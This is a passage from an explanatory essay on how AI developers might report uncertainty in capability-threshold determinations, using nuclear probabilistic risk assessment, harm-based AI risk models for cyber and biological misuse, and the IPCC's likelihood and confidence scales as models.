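Suppose in the first round the eleven sceptics give an average of 3%, three people say 60% and two say 95%. The simple average is 25%. If those five are poor forecasters and together get a fifth of the weight, the combined figure is 17%. If they are the better forecasters and get two-thirds of the weight, it is 50%. In all three cases Anthropic would have to report that it had not shown the model to be below the threshold.

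But suppose the discussion shows that the five had misread the question, and each of them privately changes their answer to 5%. The simple average then falls to just under 4%, and Anthropic could report "below". Anthropic said roughly this had happened in February, but here readers would see both rounds of answers and know that the sceptics had the same chance to change their minds.

Hanea and Nane call Cooke's method "fairly demanding", and a developer that releases a new model every few weeks may not want to repeat it each time. But most of the work is in writing the questions, which the developer could largely reuse. If each of the 16 people spent three hours on the survey, it would take 48 hours of staff time, which is not much for what had become the main evidence behind the determination.

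## How nuclear risk assessment reports uncertainty about accidents not yet seen

In its February survey, Anthropic asked each person for a verdict on the whole question. Nuclear engineers used a different method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), to estimate the chance of a meltdown before any large commercial reactor had had one. They estimated how often pumps, valves and operators fail, then calculated how often enough of them would fail together to melt the core. Experts still had to supply some of the inputs from judgement, but they didn't have to guess the overall chance of a meltdown.

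### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? An analyst answers them by listing scenarios, each with its likelihood and the damage it would do, and the risk is the whole list. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence, because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death.

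Some nuclear risk analysts have kept frequencies, such as one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), separate from probabilities, which they treat as degrees of belief. Analysts rarely know a frequency exactly, so they give probabilities for its possible values. For example, they might be 50% sure that core melts happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years, and 95% sure that they happen less than once in 4,000.

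### A small event tree

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety measure, depending on whether it works. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a plant loses power from the grid once every ten years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, the staff have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and they fail 25% of the time. If the core melts, the containment building lets radioactivity escape 10% of the time.

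| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation (per year) | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.1 × 0.9996 | About once in 10 years |
| Both fail, but staff restore power in time | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.75 | Once in about 33,000 years |
| The core melts and the containment holds | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.25 × 0.9 | Once in about 110,000 years |
| The core melts and the containment fails | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.25 × 0.1 | Once in a million years |

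The last two lines together give one melted core in 100,000 years. Engineers can estimate so low a rate because they can observe the steps separately. For a step with no record of its own, they draw a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

The weak point is the 0.0004, which comes from multiplying 2% by 2%. That is correct only if the generators fail independently. A single cause, such as contaminated fuel, could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one failure in ten is of this kind, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0023, and the core melts almost six times as often.

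### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to do this for real reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, commission official Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" MIT professor Norman Rasmussen led about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over as the US regulator, published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

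The team explained that it had to estimate the risks because it could not measure them. The country had about 50 such plants, which had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melted core. By the 3/*n* rule for a run with no events, that record showed only that cores melted less than about once in 67 reactor-years. The country expected to have 100 reactors by 1980, so the record could not rule out more than one melted core a year.

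Rasmussen's team drew event trees covering thousands of possible accidents at two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. It estimated the probabilities from failure rates for pumps, pipes, valves and operators, using data from other industries where nuclear records were thin. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave its probabilities an uncertainty factor of 5 either way, which makes the range for a core melt roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. In the executive summary, the team said that 100 reactors together were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 or more people in the United States, with a chance of about one in a million per year.

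### Why the range was too narrow

Critics soon objected, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). After a member of Congress raised doubts about the executive summary, the NRC set up a review group that included both critics and defenders of the study, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that its error bounds were too narrow, and in general "greatly understated".

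Lewis and colleagues could be sure that the range was too narrow, even without knowing the right answer, because they found large uncertainties that the team had left out of its calculation. The worst omission concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. The team needed the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail, and knew that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures also cause the other two rods to fail, all three fail once in a million attempts.

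The team treated these two figures as the ends of a range and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher. The team had no evidence for preferring one kind of average to the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The team then used the one-in-a-billion figure in the rest of the calculation without carrying forward the millionfold gap between the two original figures.

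Testers had found the whole shutdown system out of order at a reactor in Germany. From that one case in 659 reactor-years, the NRC's staff roughly estimated that shutdown systems were four to five times as likely to fail when needed as the study had assumed.

The team had also applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without widening the range. Many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that, at the boiling-water plant studied, cut the calculated chance of one kind of meltdown tenfold. Other errors overstated the risk. For instance, the team did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knew by how much.

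Lewis and colleagues did not object to expert judgement, and pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities that match race results remarkably well over time. But racegoers have seen many races. Where experts have no experience of an event, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, Lewis and colleagues asked for extra caution with any result that depends heavily on expert opinion. An expert asked about CB-2 is in much the same position.

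The nuclear industry disputed some of this. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, thought the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly". Yet Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which defended the study as pessimistic in reply to Lewis, concluded that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

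### How the regulator responded

In 1975 the NRC had called the study an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk. In a policy statement that NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress on January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the figure for overall risk as reliable. It also told its staff to send a copy of the Lewis review with every copy of the study.

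The NRC kept using PRA, agreeing with Lewis and colleagues that the method was sound and that the agency should use it more. Staff could use the study's figures to compare two designs or rank types of accident, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Comparisons are more trustworthy because, if an analyst has made pumps look twice as reliable as they are, two designs with similar pumps will both look too safe, but the safer one will probably still look safer.

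### Reporting the whole distribution

The NRC's next major assessment, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), is usually known by its report number, NUREG-1150. It reports a distribution for the frequency of core damage at each of five plants. In outline, a computer draws a value for every uncertain quantity from that quantity's distribution, works through the event trees and records the resulting frequency, then repeats this many times. Panels of experts supplied the distributions for some of the most uncertain quantities.

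The NRC reported the 5th percentile, median, mean and 95th percentile of each distribution. The 95th percentile was between 10 and 100 times the 5th. In *Perspectives and Uses*, the third part of the report, the NRC explains how to compare such a distribution with a safety limit by looking at how much of it lies below the limit. If the median is exactly at the limit, there is a 50% chance that the plant exceeds it, but a reader who saw only the median might think the plant had passed.

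The Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi had the lowest figures, with a median of around one in a million per year. The NRC called reporting only the median "incomplete" because the 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000. It also warned readers of its charts to treat any frequency below 1 in 100,000 with caution because of remaining uncertainties, such as events the analysts had not considered.

### Why the mean matters

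The Reactor Safety Study reported medians, and some readers mistook them for means, which were higher. Lewis and colleagues considered this mainly a failure to explain. Anyone who knows the shape and width of a distribution can calculate the mean from the median, but the width was in dispute.

Risk analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which being five times too high is as likely as being five times too low. If the 95th percentile is *k* times the median, then

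σ = ln *k* / 1.645, and mean / median = e^(σ²/2),

where σ measures the spread.

| 95th percentile ÷ median | σ | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the true value is above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 24% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 15% |

The mean rises because underestimating the accident rate by some factor misses more accidents than overestimating it by the same factor adds. Suppose a core melts either once in 1,000 reactor-years or once in 100,000, with equal probability. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is once in 10,000. Over 100,000 reactor-years, however, the higher rate would produce 100 meltdowns and the lower rate one. The average is about 50, or one in 2,000 reactor-years.

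The mean is the right figure for decisions that depend on expected loss, such as those made with the cost-loss rule. If the study's 1 in 20,000 was a median and the factor of 5 was correct, the mean was about 1 in 12,000. With the same median and a factor of 30, the mean was about 1 in 2,400, so correcting only the error bars would have made the expected number of meltdowns about five times as high.

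However, the mean is the hardest of these figures to know. With a factor of 30, about two-thirds of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where evidence is scarcest and the lognormal shape is mostly an assumption. This is a good reason to publish the percentiles as well.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a calculation, such as how often a generator fails to start. More data reduces it, and an interval shows it well.

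Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the calculation has the right structure. In the control rod example, the answer depended on whether rods fail independently. Analysts can run rival models and report all the results. In NUREG-1150, the NRC gave two sets of earthquake results, one using seismic hazard estimates from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other using estimates from the Electric Power Research Institute. An interval can also include model uncertainty if someone is willing to assign each model a probability.

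Completeness uncertainty comes from scenarios that nobody listed. An interval can't capture it, because every run of the calculation gives a missing scenario a frequency of zero. Suppose the small event tree above, with realistic uncertainty about the generators, gives a 90% interval from once in a million years to once in 30,000. If an unlisted fault melts the core once in 10,000 years, the true frequency is outside the interval. Better data on the generators would narrow the interval but wouldn't account for the missing fault.

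The main reactor pumps at Surry have seals that can fail when they lose cooling, which lets water escape from the core. Engineers did not properly recognise this danger in 1975. When the NRC's analysts included it in NUREG-1150, their estimate of how often small leaks start rose tenfold. Their estimate of core damage still fell, partly because the plant had by then connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could back up the other.

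Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line to the list, called "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. They argued that its probability can be estimated from evidence like any other, and that analysts always know at least that nothing in the category has happened yet, because it would then have its own line. The extra line makes the gap visible, but this evidence is weak. In 1978 the largest US reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, which limits "other" accidents to about 1 in 100 per reactor per year. That is 200 times the study's estimate for all the accidents it listed. To get a much lower figure, analysts have to start from a belief that unlisted accidents are rare, which their critics doubt.

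Kaplan and Garrick also replied that every alternative to a reactor has its own unlisted scenarios. This shows that incompleteness alone is no reason to reject nuclear power. But the "other" line need not be the same size for every technology, and it should be smaller for one that people have used for a century.

Members of the Lewis group disagreed on the question. Some thought accidents missing from the analysis would raise the estimate by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, a physicist, doubted that such an analysis could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than the limit set by experience.

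### What the real accidents show

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's policy statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment kept in most of the radioactivity.

The 1975 team had identified small leaks and human errors as important sources of risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these risks too little priority. In this respect, the 1975 study was more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating their total.

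The total is still hard to check. US water-cooled power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one melted core. If the true rate were the study's 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would have been about 22%, so the record is consistent with the estimate. But a 90% interval based on this record runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, so half a century of experience doesn't rule out a rate nearly 20 times the study's figure. The reactors have also changed a great deal over that time.

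The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan shows how common causes can invalidate this kind of arithmetic. A tsunami of about 14 metres hit a plant whose owner had prepared for less than 6, flooding most of the emergency generators, and three cores melted. If each of the three reactors had an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of melting each year, all three would melt in the same year about once in eight trillion years. Engineers knew about tsunamis but had badly underestimated how large one could be, so the failure was not one of completeness.

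### How far this applies to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment suits reactors better than AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical method assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a machine with known components and operating limits, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings.

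AI risk assessment also has less data to work with. An engineer can start a diesel generator hundreds of times to find out how often it fails. The nearest equivalent for biological weapons is the novice trial, which had nine successes. Reactor designs also last, so the NRC could study Surry again 15 years later, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after Opus 5.5. Unlike a generator, an attacker who finds one route blocked will try another, so the branches of an attack don't have fixed probabilities.

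Even with their better data, nuclear regulators keep safety margins that do not depend on the estimated probability of an accident. For example, a reactor's emergency cooling must cope with a break in the largest coolant pipe, however unlikely that is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine such fixed requirements with estimates of probability.

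Precautionary designations resemble those requirements, since developers apply the safeguards without waiting for a probability estimate. The resemblance is only partial, because nobody can calculate whether a classifier will stop every jailbreak the way an engineer can calculate whether a pump will deliver enough water if a pipe breaks. Touzet and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that engineers design a reactor from first principles, whereas training produces a model whose internal logic its developers can't fully explain.

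Some researchers are adapting PRA itself to AI, but developers could adopt the nuclear style of reporting straight away. A determination on CB-2, for instance, could list the three kinds of uncertainty separately:

| Kind of uncertainty | In a reactor assessment | In a CB-2 determination |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How often does a generator fail to start? | Would the ratings change if more experts took part? |
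| Model | Do control rods fail independently? | Do feasibility scores for written plans predict success in a laboratory? |
| Completeness | Which faults are missing from the event trees, as pump seals once were? | Which ways of using the model has no tester tried? |

Developers usually give an interval, if they give one at all, only for the first row.

Developers could also copy the NRC's warning about very low figures. In the earlier survey example, 16 "no" answers favoured "below" by about 170,000 to 1, but the chance that all 16 people overlooked the same thing is far greater than 1 in 170,000. A developer that does not trust its figures below 1% could report anything smaller as "under 1%" and list what its assessment left out.

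## Risk models that link an AI capability to expected harm

Nuclear engineers estimate how often meltdowns would occur, and a regulator can compare that estimate with a limit. Some researchers want to set AI capability thresholds in a similar way. They would agree on a limit for harm, estimate how much harm a model with a given capability would add, and set the threshold where the estimate exceeds the limit. A threshold determination would then be an estimate with stated inputs, so anyone who disagreed with it could say which input was wrong.

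### The 2026 harmonisation proposal

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum thresholds for all frontier developers, which any company could make stricter. For deliberate misuse, they start from the formula

E[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year at one kind of attack, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. The harm a model adds is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, summed over all kinds of attack. They then multiply by an exposure factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download. For access limited to vetted customers it ranges from 0.001 to 0.09, depending on how sophisticated the attackers are.

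Take ransomware attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. They assume that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more, that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed, and that each success would cost $4 million:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

They do the same for nine other kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and reach a total of $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with a $1 billion figure in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. That figure refers to damage from a single incident, so they use it only as a rough reference point for a yearly total.

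On this scale, $1 billion is a very low reference point. Worldwide harm from cybercrime without AI is estimated at about $500 billion a year, so any tool that raised it by 0.2% would add $1 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the estimated total comes from common attacks such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms. If the AI model is assumed never to complete a full attack on a test network, and the estimates for those common attacks are left unchanged, the total is still $49.9 billion.

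### The cyber threshold

The proposed common threshold uses a test range that imitates a corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model reaches the lowest threshold if its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero when it can use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 completed no attacks in 10 attempts. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10, and Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 in the more recent of its two evaluations. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. Under the common threshold, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

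Anterola and colleagues write that the justification for this threshold "does not depend on the dollar calculation". They chose the point at which models first completed the whole attack, partly because a cut-off such as 5% would be harder to defend. They set out to derive thresholds from harm, but their cyber threshold is an ordinary capability threshold. The harm model mainly shows why the ability matters and which forms of release need scrutiny.

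The rule is also more sensitive to luck than Anterola and colleagues intended. To stop the result from depending on a single run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. They want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, which prevents a developer from stopping at a convenient moment, but the result still depends heavily on the number chosen.

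They also plan higher thresholds for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that break into hardened targets. These thresholds matter more now that OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level.

### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | Published estimate from victim surveys and security spending, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
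| Success rate of the extra attacks on large companies | 60% | Measured on the test range, which has not been shown to predict success against real companies |
| Division of the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack | $80 billion for phishing, for example | Assumed, and adjusted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attacks because of AI | 2% to 20%, depending on the kind | Assumed |
| Exposure when only vetted customers have access | 0.1% to 9% of public exposure | Assumed, with no source |
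| Harm that defenders prevent by using AI | None | Assumed |

Anterola and colleagues say openly that they use single values throughout and do not carry the uncertainty through to the total. They do test how the total changes when they vary the $500 billion baseline. For public access, the added harm ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, which is always above the $1 billion reference point. This conclusion is fairly robust, because even with the lowest baseline, the added harm would fall to $1 billion only if the number of extra attacks were about a fourteenth of what they assume. If defenders' AI cancelled out all the added harm from common attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

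The range for vetted customers is $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion, which is below the reference point. But the range depends on exposure factors that nobody has measured, so it serves as a target for auditors to check.

Anterola and colleagues also found that their model contained two conflicting estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies. They got 60% from the test range and 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each phase, which they took from another team's ransomware study. They call this sevenfold difference an open question and use the 60%. Using 8.4% would lower their estimate of the added harm from ransomware and data theft at large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

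### Three uncertain steps

The method they build on uses probability distributions instead of single values. According to Jackson and colleagues' report on a workshop of 22 experts, analysts fit a distribution to the experts' estimates of each input. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random sampling also used in NUREG-1150, to obtain a range for the yearly damage.

With only three inputs, a formula can replace the simulation. Take the ransomware example again, and let the success rate range from 8.4% to 60%, the two conflicting estimates. Suppose (these ranges are invented) that the number of extra attacks could be ten times higher or lower than 5,000, and the harm per success twice or half $4 million. If the three are independent and lognormal, and *k* is the factor between the middle estimate and either end of a 90% range, then

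(ln *k*)² = (ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² + (ln *k*₃)².

This gives *k* ≈ 13, so the middle estimate is $4.5 billion a year and the 90% range runs from $0.3 billion to $60 billion.

| Quantity | Middle estimate | 90% range | Share of (ln *k*)² | Range of the result if this quantity were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks a year | 5,000 | 500 to 50,000 | 79% | $1.3 billion to $15 billion |
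| Chance of success | 22.4% | 8.4% to 60% | 14% | $0.4 billion to $50 billion |
| Harm per success | $4 million | $2 million to $8 million | 7% | $0.4 billion to $55 billion |

Most of the uncertainty in the harm estimate comes from the number of attacks. Even if testers ran the model on the test range a thousand times and removed all uncertainty about its success rate, the harm estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of 11 in each direction. A developer with these uncertainty ranges would learn more from studying how many criminals would use the model than from more testing.

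The example also shows that multiplying best guesses can understate expected harm. Expected harm is the mean of the distribution, about $16 billion, which is more than three times the middle estimate.

### Biology and AI research

Anterola and colleagues propose no working threshold for biology because nobody has observed any of the three numbers in the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that *N* is effectively zero. There is also no observed success rate for a complete attack, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Cyber estimates can be corrected against incident data, but there is nothing to check even careful expert estimates for biology against.

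One risk model divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. If every stage has to succeed and the physical stages remain very hard, an AI model that helps only with planning adds little risk. However, an attacker may have several routes through a stage, which raises the chance of getting through it. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Better design tools and laboratory automation may also make the physical stages easier. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the strongest models, and has been validated across companies.

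They describe a threshold that could be set if the missing estimates existed. A model would cross it if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as 2, and the uplift came at the stages that now hold attackers back. With a ratio of 2, a 10% chance that the model more than doubles attackers' success would meet the first condition. Developers have made precautionary designations without such a number.

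For automated AI research, they use the pace of progress instead of harm, because there is no precedent from which to model harm. Their threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at that pace gives the same extra progress as Anthropic's threshold of double the pace for a year, because (5 − 1) × 3 months and (2 − 1) × 12 months both equal 12 months. On a composite index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the earlier trend over the 134 days up to Mythos Preview's release.

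### A Bayesian network for cyber threats

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that the overall risk is in a given state, such as "High" or "Intolerable". A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables influence others. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that influence it.

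A very small network for phishing might have two inputs, the quality of AI-written emails and the strength of email filters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the writing is expert-level and an 80% chance that the filters are strong (these numbers are invented).

| Chance that an employee opens the email | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level writing | 10% | 30% |
| Ordinary writing | 2% | 10% |

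Overall, the chance that the employee opens the email is 8.8%. If an evaluation then shows that the writing is expert-level, that chance rises to 14%. The analyst can also use the network to reason from the outcome back to the capability. If the analyst knows only that the employee opened the email, the probability that the writing was expert-level rises from 50% to 80%.

Experts can estimate the probabilities in a risk model's tables where data are missing, and analysts can treat each estimate as a small data set. An estimate of 30% with the weight of ten cases counts as 3 successes in 10. If field data then show 9 successes in 90 cases, the combined estimate is 12 in 100. The tables still express uncertainty as probabilities, and the expert estimates count for less as real data accumulate.

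Jackson and colleagues use phishing only to illustrate the method, and they do not estimate the probability that any model has crossed a threshold. Their sample threshold includes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which would fail the clarity test, and they acknowledge that their threshold shares some of the faults they criticise in developers' thresholds. They hope to make it precise by breaking it into measurable variables, but someone still has to decide which combinations are intolerable, and they regard that as a question for society.

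Unlike a product of three numbers, a network can show how inputs depend on each other, but its tables can get too large. The table for a variable with five inputs, each with four possible states, needs 4⁵ = 1,024 rows, far more than experts could fill in carefully.

### PRA for AI

Anterola and colleagues' ten kinds of attack and the phishing network both start from dangers people already discuss. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to find dangers people have not yet discussed. Assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the outside world, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each entry at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then write out a chain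 of events leading to that harm.

For each chain, the assessors estimate severity on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood as a band of odds. They record the evidence, the assumptions, and how much the result depends on them. A spreadsheet turns these estimates into a report card of combined risks and a matrix that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood. It also logs the reasoning.

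Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes the method better suited to finding neglected dangers than to deciding whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This is a sensible precaution, but the results are not best guesses. If the chosen figure is twice the best guess at each of three steps, the final probability is eight times too high.

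### False precision and other objections

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that such poor data justified very detailed models, because detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". A total of $67.9 billion looks accurate to the nearest $100 million, but the baseline behind it could be five times too high.

Modellers have responded to this objection by using bands, publishing ranges, or aiming only for the right order of magnitude. Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to 1.47% of the public level to reach $1 billion, but say that an honest range runs from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent. Publishing a range answers the objection only if readers see it. The Reactor Safety Study included error bounds, but its executive summary still misled people. Ranges and bands can also leave a decision unsettled.

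A developer that calls a catastrophe "unlikely" without giving numbers is still assuming something about how many people would try to cause one and how often they would succeed. Readers can't examine those assumptions unless the developer writes them down.

The complaint that modellers invent their inputs is harder to answer. Insurers can check a flood model against floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop suggested testing parts of a model separately. Analysts could use the novice trial, for example, to check an estimate of how much AI helps with laboratory work. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes, or build several models with different structures. If the models give different totals for harm but rank the safeguards in the same order, the ranking deserves some trust. The NRC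 took a similar view of the Reactor Safety Study when it let staff use the figures for comparisons.

Some teams have language models play the part of experts, which is cheap and has produced estimates close to those of human experts. But it is circular to use AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are, and there are few real outcomes to check the estimates against.

Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. In the three-step example, if all three quantities rose and fell together, the range would widen from a factor of 13 in each direction to a factor of more than 50. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, which is a good reason to use fewer inputs.

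Most of these risk models describe one likely attack against one fixed defence, but attackers and defenders both change tactics, sometimes within hours. Modellers could simulate the two sides responding to each other, which would require many more assumptions, or keep the model simple and update it often. Workshop participants favoured updating after important changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. They worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

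Unlisted scenarios are a particular problem for thresholds. Workshop participants said that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways things can go wrong. A sound lower bound above the agreed limit shows that a model is over it, but showing that a model is under the limit takes an upper bound, which a list with missing scenarios can't provide. Anterola and colleagues' total isn't reliably an upper or a lower bound, because it would be too low if criminals found an eleventh kind of attack and too high if defenders gained a lot from AI.

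## The IPCC's scales of likelihood and confidence

However a developer estimates a probability, it must tell readers how far to trust the estimate, usually in a sentence or two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has faced this problem for decades. It assesses other people's research, and its findings range from thermometer readings to the future of ice sheets, whose collapse nobody has observed. It asks its authors to describe uncertainty with words from fixed lists. The current lists come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

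### Ten words for likelihood

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Over 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The three terms with asterisks are additions from the previous assessment that authors may use when appropriate. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so a probability of 65% can still count as "likely".

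Most of the likelihood ranges overlap. An outcome with a probability of 0.5% is "exceptionally unlikely", but also "very unlikely" and "unlikely". "Unlikely" therefore covers any probability from 0 to 33%. Authors who know enough to be more exact should give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, instead of using these terms.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If a developer has no idea whether its model has crossed a threshold, the phrase would wrongly imply that it had estimated the probability at about 50%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest giving the probability of each outcome, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. A developer could say that its model has a 10% probability of being above the threshold and a 90% probability of being below it.

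### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Confidence has its own scale with five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. To choose a level, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

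There is no fixed conversion from the nine combinations to the five levels. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but two teams could give the same combination different levels. The combination also affects what authors may report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
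| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |
| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement only | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |

Where authors can't assign a confidence or likelihood level, they report their ratings of the evidence and agreement, for example "limited evidence, high agreement". For every key finding, they must also write a "traceable account" of how they made those ratings.

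The IPCC used to attach numbers to confidence as well. In its fourth assessment, published in 2007, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. That made confidence a second likelihood scale with different words, and authors had no way to say that a probability of 80% rested on poor evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers and warned against interpreting confidence as a probability. Authors can now give two findings the same likelihood but different levels of confidence.

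### When authors may state a likelihood

The note also matches the form of a statement to what the authors know:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or they understand the processes behind it poorly | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
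| A range | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | Likelihood, where confidence is high or very high |
| A whole probability distribution | A graph or percentiles, where confidence is high or very high |

IPCC authors may omit the confidence level when it is high or very high, so "very unlikely" on its own implies good evidence if the author has followed the rules. The same words in a system card do not imply this, because AI developers have not adopted the rule.

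A determination on CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, would fall near the top of this table, because the threshold's wording is still partly ambiguous and nobody understands well how a model's help with planning turns into success in a laboratory. A strict IPCC author would probably report only the evidence and agreement, which would be honest but not much help to people deciding whether to release a model. They need at least a rough probability to compare costs and losses.

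### "Very unlikely, low confidence"

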